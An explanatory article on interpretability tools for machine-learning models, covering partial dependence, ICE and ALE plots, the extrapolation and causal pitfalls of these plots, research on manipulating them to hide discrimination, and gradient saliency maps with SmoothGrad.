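# Model-specific and model-agnostic interpretability tools, and the limits of saliency maps and Grad-CAM

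## The two kinds of tool and what each needs from a model

Interpretability tools help people understand how a machine-learning model turns its inputs into predictions. A bank's model, for example, might use an applicant's income, debts and age to estimate the probability of repayment. To see how income affects the predictions, an analyst can set every past applicant's income to 20,000 dollars and average the model's predictions, repeat this at 30,000 dollars and higher incomes, and plot the averages. Drawing this curve requires only the ability to run the model. A hospital's model might instead sort chest X-rays into healthy and diseased. A curve over the brightness of a single pixel would be useless to a radiologist, so the usual explanation is a heat map laid over the X-ray, with warm colours where the image counted most toward the model's answer. The best-known ways of drawing these maps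 use numbers from inside the model.

The curve comes from a *model-agnostic* tool, which only needs to feed a model inputs and read its outputs. The usual heat maps come from *model-specific* tools, which use internals such as gradients, weights or layers, so they work only for some kinds of model.

### Scores, gradients and feature maps

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one or more numbers. For the loan model, the list has three entries. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it has 150,528, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights.

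A classifier first computes one number for each class, the *class score* (also called the logit). A final step called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Many explanation tools use the score instead of the probability, since a class's probability can rise merely because the other classes' scores fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they searched for images that a network would assign strongly to one class. Suppose a picture scores 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", with no other classes. The probability of "cat" is about 73%. If the dog score drops to 0, that probability rises to 88%, though the cat score is still 2.

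The *gradient* is the list of slopes that measure how fast an output changes as each input changes slightly. If the slope for income, in thousands of dollars, is 0.02, then an extra thousand dollars adds about 0.02 to this applicant's score, though the slope may differ for the next applicant. Computing the gradient of a neural network takes little computation because backpropagation, which is also used in training, works backward from the output layer by layer and finds every slope in a single pass. It requires only that the model be differentiable, which means that the slopes exist. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has no useful gradient because its output stays flat almost everywhere and jumps when an input crosses a threshold.

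Image classifiers often contain *convolutional layers*. Such a layer slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a *feature map*, a grid of activations that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined a network whose first layer had 96 filters, each 7 pixels square. After pooling neighbouring values, this layer produced 96 maps of 55 by 55 cells. Later layers applied the same operations to the previous layer's maps. Layer 2 responded to corners and edges, layer 4 to patterns such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects. By layer 5 the grid had shrunk to 6 by 6, but a cell in its top left corner still corresponded to the top left of the photograph. The maps then fed into fully connected layers, which have no such spatial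 arrangement.

### Explaining a model after training

People can read some simple models directly, such as a short decision tree. Deep image networks are harder to read because, according to Bau (2024) in *Salience Maps*, their computations are too long to follow and their inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. Researchers therefore apply a separate method to the trained network, an approach called *post-hoc* explanation.

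Such an explanation can be global or local. The income curve is global because it describes the model's average behaviour over a whole dataset, while a heat map for one X-ray is local because it concerns a single prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of explanation methods for microscope images of tissue, treats this distinction as independent of whether a tool is model-specific or model-agnostic. In practice, though, most methods in pathology are post-hoc, model-specific and local.

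None of this shows whether an explanation is true. An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what the model actually uses, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that confusing the two is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

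Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary tool that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They conclude that neither human approval nor better human performance can establish faithfulness. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who could would already understand the model. Likewise, a heat map centred on the lung in the X-ray looks right to a radiologist even if the network relied on a hospital's mark in the corner of the film.

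Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that every explanation simplifies, so it will misdescribe the model for some inputs, and a critic of any tool can nearly always find a counterexample. They therefore want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls this an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. They instead use indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary from task to task.

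### Tools that need only queries

The bank's curve is a *partial dependence plot* (PDP), which shows a model's average prediction as one feature is set to each value in a range. An *individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot* shows a separate curve for each data point instead of the average. With 1,000 applicants and 20 income levels, the analyst needs 20,000 predictions, and the same predictions produce both plots. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced ICE plots as a tool for any supervised learning algorithm, meaning one that learns from examples with known answers.

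*Occlusion* applies the same idea to pictures. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced *LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME makes many copies of one input with random parts missing, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most. The weights in that sum are the explanation. The parts are words for text and superpixels for images, where superpixels are patches of similar neighbouring pixels that LIME greys out. This choice of parts limits what the explanation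 can express. *Why Should I Trust You?* gives the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and missing patches can reveal.

*SHAP* (Shapley additive explanations) gives each input feature a number, called an *attribution*, for how much it contributed to one prediction. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. These changes depend on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages each feature's change over all possible orders. The attributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one.

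SHAP includes both model-agnostic and model-specific methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a quantity and offers several ways to estimate it. Kernel SHAP only needs to query the model. For a linear model with independent features, Linear SHAP needs no queries and instead multiplies each feature's weight by its distance from the average, so an income 10,000 dollars above average, with a weight of 0.02 per thousand dollars, gets an attribution of 0.2. Deep SHAP passes values backward through the layers of a neural network. Knowing that someone "used SHAP" therefore tells us what they were estimating but not what access they had to the model.

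### Tools that need gradients or layers

A *saliency map* is an attribution for an image, drawn as a heat map over its pixels or regions. The simplest version, from Simonyan and colleagues, colours each pixel by the size of the class score's slope with respect to that pixel's value. *SmoothGrad* averages such maps over many noisy copies of the image. Both require a differentiable model and enough access to compute its slopes. Both also work on inputs other than images. For example, a bank with a neural network could compute the slopes for income and debts.

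Grad-CAM also requires a network to have feature maps whose cells correspond to places in the image, because it makes a coarse heat map by weighting a layer's feature maps by their average gradients. The loan network has no such maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed Grad-CAM to loosen the stricter requirement of its predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), which worked only for networks that average their last feature maps and pass the averages straight to the output. Anyone with a different network had to rebuild and retrain it. The rebuilt version of VGG-16, a standard network, got 33.4% of its first answers wrong, compared with 30.4% for the original. Grad-CAM doesn't require changing the network. "Model-specific" methods therefore range from those that work for one network design to those that work for any model with gradients.

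| Tool | Access it needs | Models it works for | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDP | Predictions | Any | One average curve per feature |
| ICE plot | Predictions | Any | One curve per data point |
| Occlusion | Predictions | Any image model | Heat map |
| LIME | Predictions | Any | Weights on words, table columns or image patches |
| SHAP | Predictions (Kernel SHAP); weights or layers (Linear and Deep SHAP) | Any; linear models; neural networks | One attribution per feature |
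| Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad | Slopes of the class score for each input | Any differentiable model | Heat map, pixel by pixel |
| Grad-CAM | A layer's feature maps and the gradients at that layer | Networks with spatial feature maps | Coarse heat map |

The second column does not determine the last. Occlusion and LIME are model-agnostic, but on images they also produce heat maps, so a reader who sees only the picture may not be able to tell which kind of tool made it. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their Grad-CAM maps look very similar to occlusion maps and take orders of magnitude less computation.

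A hospital that buys a sealed product from a vendor can only use tools that work without access to the model's internals. Innani and colleagues point out that occlusion and LIME still work there, because they don't use gradients or weights. They also note that some methods of this family need thousands of runs for one tissue slide, and that a slide with a solid patch pasted on it no longer looks like tissue. The model's output may then change as much because the patch is unfamiliar as because it hides the tissue beneath.

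### The case for each kind

Christoph Molnar, a statistician who wrote a widely read online textbook on interpretable machine learning, argues in his chapter *Methods Overview* that the biggest strength of model-agnostic tools is their flexibility. A bank can replace its boosted trees with another model and still draw the same kind of income curve, or keep the trees and change the plot. If it had relied on the coefficients of a linear regression, it would need a new kind of explanation when it changed models.

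Molnar takes the argument from *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, the inventors of LIME, who particularly stressed comparing models. They explained how two classifiers judged whether the sentence "This is not bad" is positive. One added up weights for single words, and the other was a recurrent neural network that used a numerical summary of the whole sentence. LIME described both with the same kind of bar chart of words. In the neural network's chart, "not" and "bad" both counted as positive, which makes sense only when the two words are read together. Model-specific measures don't provide a common format for comparison. The textbook chapter *Interpretable Machine Learning* notes that the usual importance measure for a linear model is a test statistic, while for a random forest it is the accuracy lost when someone shuffles a feature,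 and the two numbers have no shared scale.

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that local explanations of a flexible model may contradict one another, since the model can use the same feature differently in different cases. They also concede that a black box may be unacceptable where the law requires an exact explanation, however well a tool describes the model. The survey *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) lists another drawback, which is that a method that queries the model at random points can give somewhat different answers from one run to the next.

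In *Neural Network Interpretation*, Molnar himself gives two reasons to prefer specialised tools for neural networks. One is speed. A gradient saliency map takes a single backward pass, and Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward one. In 2016, LIME needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, Google's image network. Hardware has become faster since, but LIME still has to run the model many times, while a gradient method runs it once.

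The other reason is that networks learn features in their hidden layers that queries alone do not expose. In Zeiler and Fergus's example, a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in layer 5 responded to the lettering. But sliding the grey square over the picture showed that the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. Occlusion alone would have missed the response to the lettering, and someone who looked only at the strongest feature map would have mistaken the lettering for the reason behind the classifier's answer.

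## Partial dependence and ICE plots

The partial dependence plot comes from *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001), a paper on gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding up many small decision trees. Hundreds of trees are too many to read, so Friedman wanted to plot how the model's output depends on one or two inputs.

### Computing the average curve

Call the features to plot $S$ and all the others $C$. The partial dependence function is

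$$PD_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_C}\left[f(x_S, X_C)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x_S$ is a chosen value of the plotted features. The expectation is an average over the values that the other features take in the population. In practice an analyst averages over the $n$ rows of a dataset instead:

$$\widehat{PD}_S(x_S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_S, x_{C,i})$$

For the bank's income curve, the steps are:

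1. Choose a grid of $K$ incomes, such as 20 values between 20,000 and 200,000 dollars.
2. Copy the table of past applicants and overwrite every income with the first grid value, leaving debts and ages alone.
3. Run the model on all $n$ rows of the copy and average the predictions.
4. Do the same for the other grid values, then plot the $K$ averages against the $K$ incomes.

Computing partial dependence for one feature takes $n \times K$ predictions, where $n$ is the number of rows and $K$ is the number of grid values. A surface for two features with $K$ values each takes $n \times K^2$, so 1,000 applicants and a grid of 20 incomes by 20 debts require 400,000 predictions. Analysts with large datasets often use a random sample of the rows.

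For decision trees, Friedman gave a faster, model-specific way to draw the curve that needs only the tree and not the data. At a split on income, the calculation follows the branch that the chosen income falls into. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way.

The average in the definition covers all applicants, whatever they actually earn. Friedman argued against averaging only over applicants who earn roughly the income in question. Suppose the model's score is 0.02 times income minus 0.03 times debts, both in thousands of dollars, and that applicants who earn 1,000 dollars more also owe 500 dollars more on average. The PDP for income rises by 0.02 per thousand dollars, which matches the model's coefficient for income. A curve that averages only over applicants with similar incomes rises by only 0.005, because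 it includes the effect of the extra debts.

A partial dependence plot recovers a feature's contribution up to an additive constant if the model adds that contribution to a function of the other features, and up to a constant factor if the model multiplies the two.

### ICE plots and opposite effects

That constant factor can be zero. Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, where $x_2$ equals +1 in half the rows and −1 in the other half, whatever the value of $x_1$. Then

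$$PD_1(x_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 \cdot 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 \cdot (-1)) = 0$$

The PDP for $x_1$ is a flat line, even though changing $x_1$ changes every prediction. An ICE plot of the same model has two lines that cross at zero, with slope +1 for rows where $x_2 = +1$ and slope −1 for rows where $x_2 = -1$. A flat PDP can therefore mean either that the model ignores a feature or that the feature has large effects that cancel out.

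Goldstein and colleagues tested ICE plots on 1,000 simulated data points in which each unit increase in one feature lowered the outcome by 5 when another feature was negative and raised it by 5 otherwise. They trained a boosted-tree model on these points. The model's PDP was nearly flat, while its ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group.

When many curves start at different heights, their shapes are hard to compare. A *centred ICE plot* shifts each curve vertically so that it equals zero at a reference point, usually the feature's lowest or highest value in the data. In the product example, if $x_1$ runs from −1 to 1 and the curves are centred at −1, both start at 0 and they end at +2 and −2. A *derivative ICE plot* shows the slope of each curve instead of its height, which in this example gives two horizontal lines at +1 and −1. Gradient methods compute these same slopes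 for a single input.

If a feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, its ICE curves are parallel, its centred curves coincide, and its derivative plot is a single line. Departures from this pattern indicate an *interaction*, where one feature's effect depends on another. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest to predict house prices in districts of Boston. The PDP for the age of the homes was almost flat, falling slightly. But the centred curves spread apart by up to 14% of the range of prices, and the derivative plot showed that this happened mostly above an age of 60. Colouring the curves by number of rooms suggested an explanation, since predicted prices tended to rise with age where homes had many rooms and fall with age where they had few.

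The same thing happened with data from a clinical trial in which 156 depressed patients received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The model predicted their depression scores after 15 weeks. On average, switching the treatment made no difference to the prediction, but for individual patients it changed the predicted score by between −3 and +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

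Flexible models can also pick up interactions from noise, so curves that fan out do not prove that the treatments work differently for different people. Goldstein and colleagues proposed a visual test. They fitted a model with no interaction between treatment and the other features and used it to generate 19 artificial datasets. They then trained the original kind of model on each dataset, drew the 19 ICE plots, and hid the real plot among them. A viewer guessing at random would pick the real plot only 5% of the time. The depression plot was easy to pick out. For a model of wine quality, the plot for acidity was easy to confuse with an artificial one, so the evidence for an interaction was modest.

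### Correlated features and impossible inputs

ICE plots do not fix a more serious problem, which comes from step 2 of the procedure. People with high incomes usually have larger debts. When the analyst sets every income to 20,000 dollars, some rows become applicants who earn 20,000 and owe 400,000, a combination that never appears in the bank's data. Training fits the model to the rows that exist and does not constrain its predictions elsewhere, so the model *extrapolates*, and the PDP averages these arbitrary predictions with the sensible ones.

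*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. To measure the effect of pregnancy, the usual tools would evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

They also showed how models handle such inputs. In one simulation, the outcome depended only on $x_1$ and a little noise, but $x_2$ had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. They trained random forests on 200 points each. Close to the data, the forests responded only to $x_1$, but in the corners without data, where one feature was high and the other low, their predictions also changed with $x_2$.

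A tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in the same leaf, so its prediction in an empty corner comes from rows outside that corner. Depending on how the tree split, those rows may have a similar $x_1$ or a similar $x_2$. The forest averages over both kinds of tree, so the irrelevant feature appears to matter. The neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied widely from one training run to the next, and so did their curves.

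Linear regression had neither problem. The slope of its PDP equals the feature's coefficient however strongly the features are correlated, because a straight line keeps the same slope outside the data. Misleading plots therefore require both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch consider very common.

Permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much accuracy the model loses, has the same problem. Hooker and Mentch ran another simulation with ten features, five of which had equal weight in the outcome. When the features were independent, those five ranked equally in both random forests and neural networks. Once two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, those two ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger true weight.

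For importance scores, the remedy is to remove or shuffle the feature and train a new model, which takes more computing time but keeps the queries realistic. *Please Stop Permuting Features* has no equally simple remedy for curves. An analyst can make each ICE curve solid only over the values that are plausible for that row. But averaging just the solid parts would bring back the error that Friedman avoided, because the averaged curve would include the effects of the correlated feature.

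Goldstein and colleagues suggest a simple check: mark each ICE curve with a dot at the row's actual feature value. They simulated data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ were never both positive. On the curves for rows with positive $x_2$, all the dots lay where $x_1$ was negative, yet the random forest's predictions kept rising well to the right of them. The dots show which part of a curve is supported by data, though they can't show what the correct predictions would have been elsewhere.

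### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016) proposed *accumulated local effects* (ALE) as a replacement for the PDP in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, usually cited as Apley and Zhu after the 2020 journal version. ALE avoids most of the impossible inputs by moving each row only a short distance from its real value.

For the income curve, the analyst cuts the range of incomes into intervals. Take the applicants who earn between 20,000 and 30,000 dollars. The model predicts for each of them twice, once with an income of 20,000 and once with 30,000, keeping their own debts and age. The average difference is the local effect of income in that interval. The analyst does the same for every interval and adds up the local effects from left to right:

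$$\widehat{ALE}(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in N_k} \left[ f(z_k, x_{C,i}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{C,i}) \right] - \text{constant}$$

Interval $k$ runs from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. $N_k$ is the set of rows that fall in interval $k$, and $n_k$ is the number of those rows. The constant shifts the curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Taking differences keeps the effects of correlated features out of the curve. In Apley's example the model is $x_1 + x_2^2$. Moving a row across an interval of $x_1$ changes its prediction by

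$$(z_k + x_2^2) - (z_{k-1} + x_2^2) = z_k - z_{k-1}$$

The $x_2$ term cancels, so the accumulated curve is a straight line with slope 1, as it should be. Averaging the predictions themselves over rows with similar $x_1$ would leave the $x_2$ term in.

Apley tested this with 200 points scattered closely around the line $x_1 = x_2$. A decision tree with 100 leaves, trained on these points, had a PDP that was much too high at low values of $x_1$, because the tree overestimated the outcome in a corner with no data. The ALE curves stayed close to the true effects. Apley then trained a neural network on 50 fresh datasets of the same kind. The ALE curves were close to the true effects every time, while many of the PDPs were too inaccurate to be useful.

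ALE also needs fewer predictions. Each row goes through the model twice, regardless of the number of intervals, while a PDP requires $K$ predictions per row. For a census dataset of 30,162 people and 50 grid values, ALE needs about 60,000 predictions and a PDP needs 1.5 million.

But ALE still averages across rows, so it doesn't reveal opposite effects. In the example with $x_2 = \pm 1$, each interval contains as many rows with slope +1 as with slope −1, so the ALE curve is as flat as the PDP.

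The two methods disagree when features both interact and are correlated. Apley considers the model $x_1 x_2$ again, this time with normally distributed features whose correlation is $\rho$. The PDP for $x_1$ is flat, while the ALE curve is a parabola proportional to $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. With a positive correlation, rows with high $x_1$ tend to have positive $x_2$, so raising $x_1$ raises their predictions. Rows with low $x_1$ tend to have negative $x_2$, so raising $x_1$ lowers theirs. One could defend either curve as the effect of $x_1$. Apley calls the debate largely academic, since nobody should interpret a single-feature curve on its own when the interaction is that strong.

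Not everyone accepts that ALE is the better default. *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2024) cites a 2020 argument by the statistician Ulrike Grömping that PDPs are conceptually sounder. The two ends of an ALE curve are also estimated from different people. A curve for income may rise steadily from $20,000 to $200,000, but it shows the effect of small income changes on poor applicants at the low end and on rich applicants at the high end. The model would not necessarily raise a poor applicant's score by the full height of the curve if that person became rich.

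The analyst also has to choose the intervals. Wide intervals can move a row far enough to create implausible combinations again, while narrow intervals contain few rows, which makes the curve noisy. A common compromise is to give each interval the same number of rows. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which presents a rule-based prediction method, used 20 such intervals per feature to show how each feature affected the predicted risk of an event over time.

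Statisticians are still working on the extrapolation problem. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) find extrapolation errors in every non-trivial importance measure that shuffles features without restriction. They propose restricted designs for ALE plots and two ways of replacing a feature's values that account for its correlations, and report that these reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

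Even with better sampling, an analyst still has to decide what to measure. According to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025), importance measures that ignore correlations between features often give drastically different results from those that account for them, and both types have serious shortcomings. If income and debts always rise together in a dataset, it contains little information about the effect of either alone.

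### When a curve describes cause and effect

A PDP describes how a model's output changes when its input changes, but people often want to know what would happen in the world, such as whether raising a person's income would make them more likely to repay. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, recall a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital's policy was to send these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A PDP for asthma could describe that model perfectly and still lead a doctor to conclude, wrongly, that asthma protects people.

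Still, a causal reading is sometimes justified. Zhao and Hastie noticed that Friedman's formula is identical to the *back-door adjustment*, a formula that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed in 1993 for estimating causal effects from data that did not come from an experiment. Let $Y$ be the real outcome, and let $do(X_S = x_S)$ mean that someone sets the feature to $x_S$ from outside. Then

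$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_C = x_C] \, dP(x_C)$$

An accurate model approximates the expectation inside the integral, so its PDP approximates the right-hand side. The equation holds if none of the other features is an effect of the plotted feature and if together they account for every common cause of the plotted feature and the outcome. The analyst cannot confirm these conditions from the data alone and needs outside knowledge of what causes what.

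Zhao and Hastie used PDPs to study how air pollution affects Boston house prices. They assumed that pollution doesn't cause any of the other features, such as crime or distance to the centre, and that these features include all the common causes of pollution and prices. In PDPs from three kinds of model, predicted prices hardly changed until the concentration of nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then dropped. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or due to something the data do not include.

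Often the first condition fails because the plotted feature does affect the others. In an example from Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, parents' income $P$ affects school funding $F$, and both affect the starting salary $S$ of graduates. Leaving out random noise,

$$F = 2P^3, \qquad S = F - P^2$$

The PDP of a perfect model varies parents' income $P$ while holding school funding fixed, so it falls as $-P^2$. If parents became richer, school funding would rise too, and salaries would change as $2P^3 - P^2$. Raising $P$ from 0 to 1 lowers the PDP by 1 but raises salaries by 1.

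Loftus and colleagues prove that a PDP shows only the direct effect of a feature, the part that does not pass through other features. Their causal dependence plots can also show the total effect. The analyst supplies a causal model of how the features influence one another, and when the plotted feature changes, the method uses this model to update the others before computing the prediction. The plots' accuracy therefore depends on the causal model, which people seldom know with confidence. When several causal models are plausible, Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the range of curves they imply.

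The salary example also shows the effect of extrapolation. Income and funding are closely related in the data, and a random forest trained on them produced a PDP for income that rose where the true direct effect fell. In some datasets, holding the other features fixed makes no sense. For example, a country's GDP can't change while its population and GDP per person both stay the same.

### Deliberately misleading plots

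Auditors use these curves to look for discrimination. Xin and colleagues report that the US association of state insurance regulators expects insurers that set prices with tree-based models to provide plots of how each variable relates to the outcome. An insurer could manipulate these plots to hide discrimination by changing either the model or the data used to draw them.

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, kept the model and the plotted feature fixed and altered the other columns of the data table, over which the PDP averages. One of their methods makes many slightly different copies of the table, keeps those whose PDPs come closest to the attacker's target curve, and repeats the process. They tested it on artificial data and on a dataset of heart patients, where they targeted the curve for age, and measured the distance between the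 curves before and after the changes. They reversed the direction of some curves, and complex models were generally easier to manipulate than simple ones.

Friedman's result on additive models helps explain the difference. If a model adds up separate effects, changing the other columns shifts the curve up or down but can't alter its shape, so the attack works only on models with interactions. An auditor can defeat the attack by computing the plot on data from an independent source.

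Using unaltered data doesn't protect against the second attack, in which Xin and colleagues replaced the model. Their replacement contains a detector that separates realistic rows from implausible ones. The new model returns the original, possibly discriminatory prediction for realistic rows, and for implausible rows it returns a number chosen to shift the average to the value the attacker wants.

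Suppose the insurer wants the curve to show 0.10 claims a year at every age. At age 20, half the rows in the PDP calculation are implausible, such as 20-year-olds who have held a licence for 30 years, and predictions for the realistic half average 0.12. The replacement model then returns 0.08 for the implausible half, so the PDP shows the average of the two halves, 0.10, while the model still predicts an average of 0.12 for real 20-year-olds.

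Xin and colleagues tested this on French car insurance data and on COMPAS, a set of Florida offender records often used to study fairness. On held-out data, they measured how many of the original predictions stayed the same and how flat the manipulated curve became. The replacement kept almost all the predictions, while the curves for driver's age in the insurance data and for age and race in COMPAS became nearly flat. A detector that labels more rows as implausible gives the attacker more control over the curve but also changes more real predictions. In a simulation, many weak correlations between the features were enough for the manipulation to work.

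Both studies show that a flat PDP is weak evidence that a model treats people equally when the developer has a reason to want it flat, though neither suggests that an honest developer's PDP is generally wrong. ICE plots would make the second attack harder to hide. When the attacker targets a single feature, the replacement returns the same number for every implausible row at a given age, so the ICE curves would suddenly merge outside the data. Other researchers have fooled LIME and SHAP with a similar detector.

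### What to vary in an image

A PDP can plot an image classifier's average score against the red intensity of one pixel, but we would learn very little from the curve. The pixel in row 100 and column 100 is part of a dog's ear in one photograph and part of the sky in the next, so the average combines unrelated effects, whereas a feature such as income means the same thing for every applicant. Changing one pixel also rarely changes the score much.

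Extrapolation is also worse for images, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually very similar. Changing one pixel alone can put a bright red dot in a blue sky, which is as unrealistic as the applicant with an income of 20,000 dollars and debts of 400,000. Drawing the curves for all 150,528 inputs of a standard photograph, with 20 values per input and 1,000 images, would take about three billion predictions.

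Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, argue that explanations should instead refer to larger features that people can interpret, since these are more useful for understanding how to change a model's behaviour. One option is to vary a region of the image, as occlusion does. The result for one patch amounts to an ICE curve with two points, one with the patch visible and one with it grey, though an image with a grey patch is an unusual input.

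Another option is to vary a measurable property of the whole image, such as brightness. A hospital could darken each chest X-ray in ten steps and record the classifier's score for "diseased" at each step. Plotting score against brightness gives an ICE curve for each X-ray, and the average of these curves is the PDP. The horizontal axis has the same meaning for every X-ray. If the curves slope steeply, the classifier may perform differently on films from a machine with another exposure setting.

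The feature can also be a concept, such as whether the patient has a pacemaker. Concepts are often hard to vary directly. Editing a pacemaker into an X-ray convincingly is difficult, so an analyst might compare the scores of X-rays with and without one. Sani and colleagues warn that such comparisons suffer from *confounding*, which means that something else influences both the concept and the prediction. Patients with pacemakers are usually older, for example, and the classifier may be responding to other signs of age in the image. This problem does not arise with single pixels, because the model's output depends only on the pixels.

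## Gradient saliency maps and SmoothGrad

A gradient saliency map uses only the slope of each pixel's ICE curve at the pixel's actual value. The calculation uses only the real photograph, so it avoids unrealistic inputs, and it is far faster than drawing the full curves. However, the slope describes only how the model's output responds to very small changes in the pixel's value.

### From slopes to a heat map

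In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single prediction by the gradient of the class probability. They tried this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. Epoxides, a type of chemical group, usually make a compound more likely to cause mutations, and the model's gradient for that feature was positive for almost all the non-steroids that contained one. For steroids, the gradient was just below zero. Chemists already knew that epoxides lack their usual effect in steroids, but the explanation method had no access to that knowledge.

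Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to photographs, using the class score in place of the probability. They started from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear model approximates it:

$$S_c(x) \approx S_c(x_0) + \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_{0,i}), \qquad w_i = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\right|_{x_0}$$

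The slopes $w_i$ play the part of the weights. Turning them into a picture takes four steps:

1. Run the network forward on the image and choose a class, usually the top prediction.
2. Run backpropagation from that class's score down to the pixels. Each pixel gets three slopes, one each for red, green and blue.
3. Take the absolute value of the slopes and keep the largest of the three.
4. Cap the most extreme values and convert the rest to colours.

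After the last two steps, a pixel with slopes of 0.1, −0.6 and 0.2 gets the value 0.6, so the map no longer shows which colour mattered or whether more of it would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Their explanation is that the sign depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one have slopes of opposite sign. The sign is informative for images without this variation, such as handwritten digits that are always white on black.

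A few pixels usually have far steeper slopes than the rest, so without capping the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues cap at the 99th percentile, which gives the steepest 500 or so pixels of a 224 by 224 photograph the same brightness.

Gradient saliency maps contain information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues entered a 2013 contest in which programs had to name an object and draw a box around it. They used the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients to estimate the object's colours, separated it from the background by colour, and drew the box around the result. Their error rate was 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winning program had been trained on boxes, while their network had been trained only on class labels. Finding objects this way doesn't establish that the network relied on them, since a network that recognised boats by the water might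 also respond to the boat.

### Noise and saturation

Most gradient maps look like scattered bright dots that only roughly follow the object. The network may in fact depend on scattered pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the dots appear because the gradient fluctuates with tiny changes to the image. They changed one photograph in small steps into a slightly noisy copy that a person could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel changed considerably.

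This is unsurprising because image networks are usually built from *ReLUs* (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The output of a ReLU network therefore forms a surface of many flat pieces joined at creases, and the gradient can jump at every crease even where the output barely changes.

Gradient maps can also miss an important feature, even when the slopes are perfectly steady. The model $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ has one input, and its output rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so a gradient map would leave this feature dark, although it is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. Researchers call this *saturation*. It can happen in an image classifier when the evidence for a class is already so strong that slightly more or less of it makes no difference to the output.

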